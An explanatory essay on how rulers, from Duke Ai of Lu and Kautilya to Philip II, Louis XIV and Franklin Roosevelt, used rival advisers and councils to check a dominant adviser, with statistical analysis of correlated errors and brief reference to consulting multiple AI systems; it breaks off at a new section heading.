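# Competing councils and multiple advocacy as checks on a single dominant adviser

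## Why a ruler would want more than one adviser

Decision-makers who cannot see things for themselves depend on the people who report to them. A dominant adviser is one person, or one united group, through whom most of a decision-maker's information passes. Such an adviser can mislead by lying, leaving things out or being mistaken, and the decision-maker has little to check the adviser's account against. For more than two thousand years, rulers and writers on government have tried to solve this problem by having several people give advice. Kings kept rival ministers and councils, Franklin Roosevelt gave his assistants overlapping tasks, the political scientist Alexander George designed a managed debate among advocates of different policies, and governments set up competing intelligence assessments. Anyone who takes advice from artificial intelligence can now do the same, since several companies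 build systems that answer the same questions. Whether this works depends on how much the advisers really differ, and having many advisers does not guarantee that they do.

### The Duke of Lu's court

The *Han Feizi*, a collection of Chinese essays traditionally ascribed to the third-century BCE thinker Han Fei, has a story on this point (chapter 30, "Seven Tacts" in W. K. Liao's translation). Duke Ai ruled the state of Lu, where the Ji, a family of hereditary ministers, held most of the power. He told Confucius that he was puzzled by the proverb that a man who consults no crowd goes astray, because he consulted his ministers about everything and the state still grew more disordered. Confucius replied that under a clear-sighted ruler, some ministers know about a matter and others do not, so they can debate it openly in front of him. In Lu, he said, the whole state had become one man because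 every minister matched his words to those of the Ji, so the duke would be no better off even if he questioned everyone within his borders.

In the chapter's second version of the story, Yan Ying, a minister visiting from the state of Qi, gives the answer, and the proverb is that without three men, one goes astray. He explains that if one man gets a matter wrong, the other two will get it right, so three are enough to count as a crowd. Lu had hundreds and thousands of officials, but they all spoke for the private interest of the Ji, so the duke was in effect hearing from one man instead of three.

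In Confucius's version, the duke lacks the debate that ministers with different knowledge would have had. Yan Ying has in mind something closer to a vote, in which a majority corrects one man's mistake if the others formed their opinions separately. In both versions, the duke had a dominant adviser without knowing it, which could have happened even if he never spoke to the Ji.

Han Fei regarded this as an ordinary danger of courts. In *Precautions Within the Palace*, another chapter of the book, high ministers "work as one man to cloud the vision of the ruler" while pretending to be enemies so that nobody suspects them of conspiring. Visible quarrels are therefore poor evidence that advisers are independent. In *Submerged by Absolute Power*, Pines (2013) writes that he knows of no other text so preoccupied with guarding a ruler's authority, above all against his own entourage. He also finds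 a paradox in Han Fei's advice. Han Fei saw that the ruler might himself be inadequate and so wanted him to intervene in policy as little as possible, but this hands the real decisions back to the entourage. Han Fei also had interests of his own, and Pines notes that in some chapters he appears as a man who would manipulate a ruler to advance his career.

### How many ministers, and how to hear them

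In *Kautilya's Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on government, Kautilya argues that a king must employ ministers and hear their opinion because "a single wheel can never move". The chapter on councils, in Shamasastry's translation (1956), *Kautilya Arthashastra*, presents a dispute among earlier teachers. Bharadvaja wants the king to deliberate alone, because ministers have their own ministers, who have others in turn, and secrets pass from one to the next. Vishalaksha objects that one person cannot infer the whole of a matter from the part he sees, and wants the king to hear everybody, even a child who talks sense. Parashara suggests a compromise in which the king describes a similar case to his ministers and asks what they would do, so that he gets their opinions without revealing his plan. Pishuna answers that people give half-hearted advice on remote matters, so the king should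 ask only those he believes capable of a decisive opinion on the work in hand.

Kautilya thinks that this way of seeking advice has no end, so he recommends consulting three or four ministers instead. A single minister may reach no definite conclusion on a complicated issue, and "proceeds wilfully and without restraint". Two ministers may overpower the king by acting together, or endanger him by falling out. With more than four, the king struggles to reach a decision and to keep the matter secret.

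He does not explain why three ministers should avoid the problems of two, but the reason is probably that two ministers can turn the council into one adviser with a single bargain, and if they quarrel, the king has only one man's word against another's. A third minister would make the bargain harder to keep and give the king some way of settling the quarrel. Three ministers could still collude, that is, coordinate, openly or tacitly, on what the decision-maker hears.

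The rule is also flexible, since the king may consult one minister, two or none, depending on the place, the time and the work. Other schools prescribed twelve, sixteen or twenty members for the larger assembly of ministers, but Kautilya would have as many as the realm needs. He recalls that the god Indra had a thousand sages in his assembly who served as his eyes. So he wants many people to observe for the king, but only a few to join secret deliberations. In an emergency the king calls both bodies together and follows either the majority's suggestion or whatever course they show will succeed. In ordinary business he may question ministers "either individually or collectively", and he judges them by the reasons they give.

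In *Of Counsel*, an essay of the early seventeenth century, the English statesman Francis Bacon recommended that a king hear his advisers both individually and together. In private, men speak more freely but are more likely to indulge their own whims, while in company they are more respectful but more likely to give way to the whims of others. Bacon would therefore hear lesser men mostly in private, to preserve their freedom, and great men mostly in company, to keep them respectful. He also warned that the few at the upper end of a long table sway all the business. A king who presides should hide his own inclination, he added, or his counsellors will "sing him a song of placebo", meaning tell him what pleases him.

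Bacon names two conditions under which counsellors have stripped a prince of his power: "an over-greatness in one counsellor, or an over-strict combination in divers" (several). The Ji at the court of Lu met both conditions. But Bacon is much more optimistic than Han Fei. He thinks princes soon discover and correct such problems, because counsellors are seldom so united that none keeps watch over another, and the king commonly hears of it when one gives advice out of faction or private interest.

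That is plausible if only some of the counsellors have combined, but much less so if all of them have. Then no one is left to keep watch, and the king hears only agreement, as he would if the advice were good. Bacon also did not want to turn the whole council into a contest. For committees that prepare business, he preferred indifferent (that is, impartial) people to a balance made by "putting in those, that are strong on both sides". He saw rivalry as a safeguard against dishonesty but a poor way of preparing a question.

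### What a second adviser can add

These writers do not distinguish between several reasons for wanting another adviser. Suppose a minister tells a king how many enemy soldiers are at the frontier, and the king sends for someone else.

The newcomer may know things the minister doesn't, because he has been to a part of the frontier where the minister has no agents. Vishalaksha meant this when he wrote of inferring the whole from a part.

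A second adviser who knows nothing new can still help a ruler, because he may make different errors from the first. For example, both might read the same reports, but only the first might mistake a supply camp for a garrison. Yan Ying's three men help the ruler in this way.

Another adviser may have a motive to expose the minister. If he wants the minister's post, or wants peace where the minister wants war, he gains by showing that the minister's figure is inflated. Advisers have opposed interests when they want different outcomes, so that each gains by exposing what the other hides. Bacon's watchful counsellor may have such a motive.

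An old friend of the minister might bring fresh information but never contradict him, while a bitter rival with no better information or judgment might be the only man at court to mention that the minister's cousin supplies the army with grain. The remedies also differ. Hearing advisers separately keeps one from copying another's mistakes, and giving them separate sources widens what they know, but neither gives anyone a reason to speak up. The duke's officials must have known many different things between them, but none of them stood to gain by telling him.

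### Three advisers and a majority

A ruler can be right more often by following the majority of several advisers than by following one, if their errors are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three advisers are each right 70% of the time, with one adviser's error making another's no more or less likely. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, it is right 83.7% of the time.

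If advisers are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time, whether there are three of them or a thousand.

Part of Kautilya's worry about two advisers holds up. If two independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of questions, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on the remaining 42%. A king who settles their disagreements by tossing a coin is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, no better than with one adviser. Their disagreements do show him which questions need more work, though, and when they agree they are right about 84% of the time (49 out of 58).

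The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. Three independent advisers who are each right 40% of the time will have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

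Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, because keeping advisers apart does not guarantee it. People who have never spoken may still rely on the same witness, have learned the same concepts and methods, or work under the same distracting conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these common causes, and they usually make people right or wrong about the same things. Bacon's private hearings stop counsellors from swaying each other, but the counsellors could still all be misled by the same forged letter.

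A common cause of error can limit the benefit of adding advisers. Suppose that on three questions out of four the evidence at court is sound and each adviser is right 80% of the time, while on the fourth the evidence misleads and each is right only 40% of the time. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 76.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% if their errors were independent. A majority of eleven is right about 80% of the time. Adding more advisers after that lowers the figure towards 75%, because a very large council is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads.

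### The effective number of advisers

A ruler often asks advisers to estimate a quantity, such as how many soldiers or how much grain, and can average their answers. Advisers' errors are correlated when they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Statisticians measure this tendency for a pair of advisers with a correlation r, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when their errors rise and fall in exact proportion.

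Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, so each one's error has the same variance, V (the average squared distance from the mean), and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r.

1. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n terms of size V, one for each adviser, and n(n − 1) terms of size rV, one for each ordered pair.
2. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n². The average therefore has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
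3. The average of m fully independent advisers has variance V/m.
4. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of advisers, meaning the number of fully independent advisers who would be as informative as the correlated ones the ruler consulted. For three advisers with a correlation of r = 0.2, m is 3/1.4, or about 2.1, so this seemingly mild correlation loses the ruler the equivalent of almost one adviser.

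The formula also limits the effective number of advisers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI systems that act as judges, divides the top and bottom by n, which gives an effective number of 1/(r + (1 − r)/n). As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, so for any positive r the effective number approaches 1/r but cannot exceed it. With r = 0.2, a council of any size is worth at most five independent advisers.

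| Advisers consulted | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Going from three advisers to ten helps a good deal when r, the correlation between their errors, is 0.1, and very little when it is 0.5. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated limits for experts and other sources whose errors depend on one another, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), took up the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of AI judges and found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes.

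The formula is only a rough guide for votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, extends it to majorities by approximating the number of correct votes with a bell curve. By that approximation, the majority of three advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right about 74% of the time if r = 0.2, compared with roughly 78% if the advisers are independent.

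But the pattern of errors matters as well as the average correlation. Suppose two of the three advisers are wrong on 45% of questions, each pair equally often, and nobody is wrong on the other 55%. Each adviser is still wrong 30% of the time, but the majority is right only 55% of the time, which is worse than listening to any one of them. By the formula, this council still has 1.9 effective advisers.

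A ruler seldom knows how his advisers' errors are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) examines the choice facing someone who understands each source on its own but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best result he can guarantee in the worst case. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, he can achieve this by using one source and ignoring the rest. In more complicated decisions he combines several, but the decision itself limits how many he needs. This standard is severe because it assumes the most harmful correlation possible, and a ruler who has watched his advisers over many decisions can do better. Still, he needs some reason to think that his advisers err differently before he takes comfort in their number.

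### Errors that no averaging removes

Correlated errors vary from one question to the next, whereas a shared bias affects all the advisers in the same way on every question. Averaging their opinions does not reduce it. Suppose everybody at court believes that a prudent man errs on the high side, so every adviser overstates the enemy's numbers by 2,000 men on average. Each also makes an individual error of typically 3,000 men in either direction. Each estimate is then the truth, plus 2,000, plus the individual error. When the ruler averages n estimates, he adds up n copies of the 2,000 and divides by n, so the average still includes the full 2,000.

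Averaging the advisers' estimates reduces their individual errors but not the bias they share. The typical error is the square root of the bias squared plus the variance, which comes to about 3,600 men for one adviser and about 2,900 for three whose individual errors have a correlation of 0.2. An unlimited number of advisers with wholly independent individual errors would still be off by 2,000, the size of the shared bias. Because their average would hardly vary, the ruler would probably be more confident in it.

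The effective number of advisers does not reflect a bias they all share. It depends on the correlation between their errors, which measures how the errors vary together around their averages, not how large those averages are. Three advisers whose errors are uncorrelated have an effective number of three even if they all lean the same way. To find a shared bias, the ruler has to compare past advice with what turned out to be true, or listen to someone who does not have that bias.

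An adviser with the opposite bias can cancel out another's bias when a ruler averages their advice, but only if the two biases are about equal. He is more useful for the evidence he can find. An adviser who wants peace has a reason to find the muster rolls that show the enemy's regiments at half strength. If the king can check the rolls, that adviser outweighs ten who repeat the higher figure, though he would lose a vote ten to one. Opposed interests therefore help a ruler much more when he judges the reasons, as Kautilya recommended, than when he counts votes. A rival may exaggerate as freely as the man he attacks, and economists have built formal models of when a listener can still learn from such people. The minister under attack also has good reason to bribe his rival or have him sent away from court.

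## Rival ministers and councils in Habsburg Spain and Louis XIV's France

Some rulers deliberately kept rival advisers in office together. The Emperor Charles V, who also ruled Spain, explained his reasons for doing so to his son, the future Philip II, in May 1543. Charles was leaving to fight the French, and Philip, aged fifteen, was to govern Spain as regent. Charles sent him two letters of instruction from the Catalan port of Palamós. Philip was to read the first, dated 4 May, in front of his old governor, Juan de Zúñiga. The second, dated 6 May, was for Philip alone, and Charles told him to hide it even from his wife. According to Ball and Parker's *Cómo ser rey* (2014), the many corrections in the originals prove that Charles wrote both letters alone and in secret.

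### The instructions from Palamós

*Instrucciones y consejos del Emperador Carlos V a su hijo Felipe II* (Laiglesia, 1908) prints the Spanish text of Charles's secret letter to Philip. Charles reminds his son of the passions and near-factions among his servants, who show each other every affection in public and do the opposite in secret. Juan Pardo de Tavera, cardinal and archbishop of Toledo, led one faction, and Francisco de los Cobos, the secretary who ran the emperor's finances, led the other. Charles named both to advise Philip on government. He wrote that he had put them together, although they headed the factions, so that Philip would not be left in the hands of either one.

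Charles expected each man to try to win Philip over and make himself necessary. He told Philip to honour Tavera and believe him on questions of virtue, but to discuss business with many people and never put himself in the hands of Tavera or any other one man. Charles admitted that relying on one man was more restful, but people would then say that somebody governed Philip, and they might be right. He warned that the favoured man would grow proud and make a thousand mistakes, and that everyone else would have a grievance.

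The duke of Alba had wanted to join Tavera and Cobos. Charles refused because he did not think great nobles should help govern the kingdom, and he guessed that Alba would join whichever faction suited him. He warned Philip that the duke was ambitious despite his show of humility, and would try to gain influence over him by any means, perhaps even through women. But he also told Philip to honour Alba and employ him in matters of state and war, since he considered Alba the best man they had.

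Charles thought Cobos was loyal and knew his affairs better than anyone else. But Cobos was ageing, worked less hard than before, and had a wife who drew him into quarrels and hurt his reputation by taking small presents. Charles advised Philip to use him, but not on his own and with no more authority than the official instructions gave him. Zúñiga sided with Tavera and resented Cobos, whom he blamed for the rewards he had not received. If Philip had to fill the second of the two chief treasury posts, Charles wanted him to choose Zúñiga, because he and Cobos would make "una buena mezcla", a good mixture.

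The letter also told Philip what each adviser wanted, which he could not easily have learned from the advisers themselves. If he knew that Zúñiga envied Cobos's rewards, he could discount some of what Zúñiga said about Cobos and still listen to him on other subjects. Charles also warned Philip about people who seemed harmless. Philip's tutor, Juan Martínez Silíceo, had been too anxious to please him in his studies and was now also his confessor, so Charles suggested finding a good friar to replace him as confessor.

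Charles also knew that one man could control a council. He had heard that the count of Osorno dominated the Council of the Orders, which managed Spain's military orders, and he told Philip to make sure its members were free. He thought the president of the Council of Castile was too much under Cobos's influence. In the letter of 4 May, he had asked Philip to protect the councillors' liberty "para que sus botos sean libres" (so that their votes are free), and to watch for friendships that made them partial.

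This balance depended on particular people, and it did not last long. Tavera died in 1545, Zúñiga in 1546 and Cobos in 1547.

### Councils and their written advice

The permanent councils ranked below these few men. Some dealt with a territory, such as Castile, Aragon or the Indies (Spain's American possessions), and others with a subject, such as finance, war or the Inquisition. The Council of State discussed foreign policy and matters that affected the whole monarchy. Philip, who became king of Spain in 1556, added councils for Portugal and Flanders as his government grew.

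A council gave its advice in a document called a consulta. The usual procedure went as follows.

1. A viceroy's letter, a petition or a question from the king reached the council's secretary, who put it before the members.
2. The members discussed it and gave their opinions.
3. The secretary wrote the consulta, which described the problem and the majority's recommendation. If members disagreed, he added their separate opinions and reasons.
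4. The king read it, usually away from the council, and wrote his decision in the margin or on the back. He could accept the majority's advice, follow a dissenter, ask for more information or send the paper to somebody else for comment.
5. The secretary turned the king's note into orders.

In 1543 part of this still happened face to face. In the official instructions of 1 May, which Laiglesia also printed, Charles told Philip to hold regular consultas with the Council of Castile. When a question needed more thought, Philip was to say so and then discuss it with Tavera, Cobos and the council's president, who would take the answer back. This gave Philip a second opinion on the council's advice, although it always came from the same three men.

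As king, Philip preferred to work on paper. The historian Fernando Bouza writes in La Aventura de la Historia that Philip noted his doubts, complaints and surprise in the margins of documents, sometimes while travelling by coach or ship. Officials knew this and left wide margins for his notes.

The consulta let the king judge his councillors' reasons, as Kautilya had recommended, instead of only counting their votes. By staying away from the council's meetings, he also kept his own opinion hidden, as Bacon later advised kings to do.

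In practice, however, the councillors could often find out what Philip thought. In *The Courtier and the King*, a life of Philip's favourite Ruy Gómez de Silva, Boyden (1995) writes that Ruy Gómez spoke for the king in the Council of State. Unlike most people, he saw Philip regularly, and foreign ambassadors relied on him to learn what the king wanted. Boyden compares his role in the early 1560s to that of a modern executive's chief of staff, who can largely control what information reaches his superior. For much business at court, Philip therefore had something close to a dominant adviser, despite the councils.

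A favourite could also influence a consulta before the king saw it. When the viceroy of Sicily blocked a grain shipment belonging to the admiral of Castile, the admiral's agent asked Ruy Gómez for help. The case had gone to the Council of Italy, so Ruy Gómez wrote to one of its members asking him to present it favourably to the others, told the council's secretary to have the order ready, and sent his own servant, Juan de Escobedo, to press both requests in person. The admiral had a royal licence, so the result may have been fair, but a king reading the council's advice in such a case could not have known that one man had arranged it.

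### Alba, Ruy Gómez and the Netherlands in 1566

Ruy Gómez's main rival was the Duke of Alba, who came from one of the greatest families in Castile and was Spain's most experienced general. Ruy Gómez was the second son of a minor Portuguese nobleman, had come to Spain as a page at about age nine, and owed his position to Philip's friendship. Boyden dates the bitter antagonism at court from late 1557. It was still going on when the Netherlands, which Philip also ruled, became almost ungovernable in 1566.

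Parker (2005) describes the crisis in detail. Philip's half-sister, Margaret of Parma, governed the Netherlands for him. In July she warned that he must either take up arms against the Calvinists, who were gathering in growing numbers, or make concessions. Philip had to keep his forces in the Mediterranean until he knew where the Turkish fleet would attack, so he made concessions, then declared before a notary that they did not bind him. In August, Calvinist crowds wrecked the images in some 400 churches. Parker estimates that fewer than a thousand people were responsible, but Margaret told the king that almost half the population practised heresy or sympathised with it, and that more than 200,000 people were in arms.

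On 22 September, the royal council considered the whole monarchy's position. The fleet from America had just brought more than four million ducats, the sultan was busy in Hungary, and the governments of France and England were too weak to interfere. Correspondents in Italy warned that Milan and Naples would rebel too if the Netherlands went unpunished. Everyone agreed that only force could restore the king's authority. They recommended moving 10,000 Spanish veterans from Italy to Luxembourg, where 60,000 locally raised troops would join them.

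The council met again on 29 October to decide how much force to use and who should control it. Some members wanted Philip to go in person with a small number of troops, arguing that nobody else commanded enough respect to make the right concessions from a position of strength. Others answered that he could not travel safely. They said this was because William of Orange and the count of Egmont, both suspect nobles, governed the coastal provinces, and Protestants might assassinate him if he went through France. They wanted to send the veterans under a reliable general, who would crush the opposition before Philip followed by sea. Alba supported this plan and wanted an army so large that the king's opponents could never defy him again.

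John Lothrop Motley's nineteenth-century history, in a passage reposted by the American Presbyterian Church, names Ruy Gómez as the leader of the other side, whom Parker does not identify. Ruy Gómez "openly counseled the king" to go to the Netherlands in person and hoped to prevent Alba's armed mission. Motley was a strong partisan of the Dutch Protestants and portrayed the two men as exact opposites, with Ruy Gómez peaceful and Alba ferocious. He also thought that Ruy Gómez acted partly to stop his rival from rising. If so, the king could not tell how much of the advice reflected conditions in the Netherlands and how much reflected the rivalry with Alba.

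After a long debate, Philip chose Alba's policy. He offered the command to the dukes of Parma and Savoy, who both refused. Alba, who had at first pleaded age and gout, accepted on 29 November. By then snow had closed the Alpine passes, and the army did not leave Milan until June 1567. Alba entered Brussels on 22 August.

By that time Margaret's own troops had defeated most of the rebels, and she begged Philip and Alba to stop the march. Alba replied by quoting her earlier letter, including its figure of more than 200,000 heretics. Philip had by then decided not to come that autumn. In a letter that he partly enciphered himself to keep it from his clerks, he suggested that Alba delay the arrests so that Orange might feel safe enough to return. But he left the timing to Alba, who arrested Egmont and other leading critics within weeks.

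Orange stayed in Germany and invaded from there in 1568. Alba defeated him, but the campaign kept the king away, and the new taxes Alba imposed to pay for his army spread the opposition. A special court he set up condemned more than 9,000 people and executed more than 1,000. When Orange invaded again in 1572, a general revolt broke out that Alba could not crush, and the war that followed lasted nearly eighty years.

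The debate of October 1566 helped Philip by giving him two reasoned plans, and each side pointed out a weakness in the other's. The alternative might also have failed, since a king with few troops might have had to choose between humiliation and flight. But nobody in either council meeting defended a settlement without an army, and both sides based their estimate of the danger largely on the reports of one frightened governor. Once Alba had taken over and Margaret had resigned, Philip had no senior official in Brussels with a reason to contradict the duke.

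### Louis XIV without a first minister

In France, Cardinal Mazarin ran the government as first minister until he died on 9 March 1661. The next day Louis XIV, who was twenty-two, told his officials that he would govern for himself. He ordered his secretaries of state to sign nothing without his command.

Louis XIV kept a very small inner council. Michel Le Tellier handled the army, Hugues de Lionne foreign affairs and Nicolas Fouquet the finances. In September Louis had Fouquet arrested, and Jean-Baptiste Colbert took his place. The king left out his mother, his brother and the great nobles, who might have expected seats.

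Louis gave his reasons in the *Memoirs for the Instruction of the Dauphin*, which he prepared for his eldest son with the help of secretaries. He advised his successors to abolish the title of first minister, because nothing was more shameful than for one man to have all the functions of a king while another had only the name. He had therefore divided his confidence among several people and matched their tasks to their talents. He explained that the jealousy of one minister often restrains the ambition of the others.

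Louis also explained why he had not chosen ministers of higher rank. He wanted their rank to show the public that he did not intend to share his authority with them, and he wanted the ministers to hope for no more than he chose to give. Charles V had likewise kept the Duke of Alba out of government, but he did so to protect his young son Philip from experienced politicians, whereas Louis wanted ministers who would depend on him.

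Most of these reasons are about keeping control, but Louis also cared about information. He wrote that he let all his subjects, whatever their rank, approach him in person or with written petitions, and that he questioned ministers about details when they least expected it, so that they would know he might do the same on any subject. The *Memoirs* are his flattering account of his own methods, written some years later, and are better evidence for what he wanted his son to believe than for how often he did these things.

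The fall of Fouquet shows what a rival can reveal. Louis at first kept Fouquet in office but appointed Colbert to work under him in the finances and watch him. Colbert wanted Fouquet gone and stood to benefit from his disgrace, so he had strong reason to look for false figures. He also knew the accounts and could explain them to a young king who had never managed a treasury.

But Colbert had also managed Mazarin's private fortune, which had grown enormously out of the same royal finances. Daniel Dessert's *Fouquet* (1987) argues that Colbert made Fouquet a scapegoat to draw attention away from the cardinal's profits and his own part in them. On that view, the king learned much more about Fouquet's dealings, which Colbert had a motive to expose, than about those that both sides preferred to leave alone.

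Afterwards, the ministers' responsibilities were divided mainly by subject. Colbert knew the finances and Le Tellier knew the army, so neither could easily correct the other. But they competed over money. Colbert had to pay for the armies that Le Tellier and his son, the marquis de Louvois, wanted to enlarge, so he had a reason to question the expense.

The king had to settle such disputes himself. In April 1671, after Colbert had argued angrily in front of him, Louis reproved him in a letter. He wrote that he would listen to the reasons of Colbert and his colleagues, but that once he had decided, he never wanted to hear about the matter again. This was an understandable way to end a quarrel, but it gave ministers reason to hesitate before mentioning new evidence they found after a decision.

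### Delay, favours and a tired king

Philip's government was slow. Ruy Gómez himself complained, in a remark Boyden quotes, that business went forward "in a sluggish and ill-considered fashion". A paper that passed through a council, the king's study and perhaps a second committee took longer than an order from one minister. The king also had to connect matters that the system separated, for example when the Council of Finance wanted to save money and the Council of War wanted to spend it.

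Division was only one cause of delay in the crisis of 1566. The fastest courier took two weeks to travel the 800 miles between the Netherlands and Spain. Philip fell ill with a fever when news of the image-breaking arrived, and the court could do no important business for a fortnight. Two commanders then turned down command of the army, and winter closed the passes. The council's disagreement took up only a small part of the eleven months between its first meeting and Alba's arrival in Brussels.

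Favours did more damage to the quality of advice. Ruy Gómez had great influence over rewards and appointments, and a Venetian ambassador reported that he always had the last word on them, so anyone who hoped for a post had a reason not to contradict him. His influence also helped the king in one respect, because people who disagreed with a royal decision could tell Ruy Gómez and expect him to pass on their objections. The marquis of Pescara did this when he opposed Philip's plan for a permanent embassy in Turin. But Philip then depended on his favourite to judge which objections to report.

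Ruy Gómez's death in 1573 delighted one of Alba's supporters, but another observer wrote that the king was alone and did not trust even his own hands. Philip had not learned from the rivalry whom to trust, and he soon came to depend on another man, Antonio Pérez, a royal secretary from Ruy Gómez's circle. Pérez handled the correspondence between Philip and his half-brother, Don John of Austria, who governed the Netherlands from 1576. He persuaded the king that Don John's secretary, Juan de Escobedo, who had once carried Ruy Gómez's messages about the grain, was encouraging Don John in dangerous schemes. Assassins hired by Pérez killed Escobedo in Madrid in March 1578, and most historians believe that Philip had consented. Philip later came to think that Pérez had deceived him, and had him arrested in 1579. The court's factions had not protected Philip, because Pérez alone handled the letters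 on this subject.

### How real were the factions?

Boyden reports that several scholars have treated the followers of Alba and Ruy Gómez as something like two parties that shaped debate in the Council of State from the 1550s until the late 1570s. Historians mainly disagree about whether these groups had coherent political ideas or were families competing for rank, royal favour and jobs. J. H. Elliott, in *Imperial Spain* (1963), linked Alba's side with Castilian nationalism and firm central control, and Ruy Gómez's with a looser monarchy that respected the laws of each territory.

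If the factions had different ideas about government, each would notice different problems, and Philip would get better advice by hearing both. If they were competing mainly for jobs, they might oppose each other on any question and change sides when a better offer came. A council of ten men who follow two patrons also gives the king closer to two independent advisers than ten.

The evidence from 1566 partly fits Elliott's view, since one group wanted the king to make concessions in person and the other wanted an overwhelming army. But several facts suggest that the factions were only loosely divided. Alba and Ruy Gómez, their leaders, both served on the commission that negotiated peace with France in 1558 and 1559. In 1564 Cardinal Granvelle, whom historians usually place closer to Alba, advised a protégé to approach Ruy Gómez because nobody had more power over the king in questions of finance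 and state. Ruy Gómez eventually gave up his claim to a valuable office in Andalusia in favor of the house of Alba. In 1543 Charles V had guessed that Alba would belong to whichever faction suited him, and the same may be true of many of the others.

The French groups lasted longer because they were families. Le Tellier's son Louvois followed him in the war ministry. Colbert's son took over the navy, and Colbert's brother became foreign minister. Roger Mettam, in *Power and Faction in Louis XIV's France* (1988), argues that such networks of relatives and clients remained central to government and that Louis had to work through them. Louis could keep both families in office but could not keep them equally strong. After Colbert died in 1683, an ally of the Le Telliers took over the finances and Louvois gained control of the royal buildings, which made the Le Telliers much stronger than the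 Colberts until Louvois died in 1691.

### Dividing counsel to learn and dividing it to rule

A ruler can divide his advisers to learn more, or to prevent any of them from becoming powerful enough to control him. To learn more, he needs at least two advisers who know about the same question, have some reason to disagree, and can each reach him. He can stay in control just by making sure that nobody holds too many offices, even if each minister has a subject to himself.

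Charles V said he paired Tavera with Cobos so that neither would control his son Philip. His plan for the treasury would also have kept Philip better informed, because Cobos and Zúñiga would both have seen the accounts and Zúñiga would have been glad to find a mistake. Keeping Alba in charge of war and out of government limited his power, but it gave Philip no second opinion on war.

The two aims can also conflict. Ministers who fear each other may hide information that their colleagues need, and a weak minister may be too dependent on the king to bring him bad news. Modern research on leaders who fragment their bureaucracies has found similar problems. Still, Louis was right to care about both aims, because a ruler who has lost control of his ministers can do little with good information, and a minister whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to be honest.

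Louis XIV was better at controlling his ministers than at checking what they told him. No minister after 1661 became as dominant as Mazarin had been, and the king could dismiss any of them. Louis had learned a great deal about the royal finances through Colbert's rivalry with Fouquet, but he gave Colbert no comparable rival inside the treasury. Anyone outside it who doubted Colbert's figures would have had to find evidence without seeing the books.

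## Franklin Roosevelt's competing assistants

Franklin Roosevelt, president of the United States from 1933 to 1945, often gave two officials the same subject, whereas Louis XIV kept his ministers jealous of one another but mostly gave them separate subjects. Roosevelt's practice is known as competitive staffing, in which a leader gives several subordinates overlapping tasks so that their rivalry brings him information and choices. Roosevelt never set out a theory of it. The usual account comes from two admirers, the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. in *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958) and the political scientist Richard Neustadt in *Presidential Power* (1960).

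Roosevelt had a small personal staff. Hess and Pfiffner (2020), in *Organizing the Presidency*, quote the journalist Joseph Alsop, who remembered two men handling the president's schedule and press relations, some very capable secretaries, and no White House staff that made policy. Advisers could walk into the president's office but had no offices of their own there. Rowling (1974) explains in *Franklin Roosevelt's advisory system* that many held agency posts while really working for the president. Meanwhile the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression, kept adding agencies, and by 1937 there were more than a hundred.

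### How rivalry brought news to the president

Schlesinger writes that Roosevelt liked to leave grants of authority incomplete and jurisdictions uncertain. If two agencies may both build sewers, for example, neither head can order the other to stop and only the president can settle the dispute, so one of them complains to Roosevelt. He then makes a decision that officials several levels below him would make if jurisdictions were clear, and he hears the case against each agency from the head of the other, who knows it best.

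Roosevelt also gave the same inquiry to two people so that he could check one report against the other. One aide told Neustadt that Roosevelt would send him to look into some complicated business. When the aide reported back after days of hard work, the president would already know what he had found, along with something he had missed. Roosevelt seldom revealed his source. After this had happened once or twice, the aide said, "you got damn careful about your information."

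Roosevelt could do this because he had private channels that bypassed his department heads. He talked to junior officials, reporters and old friends, read letters from the public, and asked his wife, Eleanor, what she had seen on her travels. In Rees and Reynolds's interview *Roosevelt's use of information*, the historian David Reynolds links Roosevelt's use of private intermediaries to his disability. His legs were paralyzed, and he could stand only with metal braces locked at the knees. He could not drop in on a department unannounced, so he needed other people to look around for him.

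This system fails if the rivals settle their differences privately, or if one is so much stronger that he wins before the president hears of the dispute. Neustadt (1960) addressed the second danger in *Memorandum on Organizing the Transition*, while advising John F. Kennedy's campaign. He told Kennedy that if he wanted both conservative and liberal advice on the economy, he should choose strong-minded competitors and give them roughly equal institutional power. If a conservative got the Treasury, a liberal on the White House staff would not be enough to balance him, and Kennedy would need at least two more competitors in the cabinet.

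### Ickes, Hopkins and the unemployed

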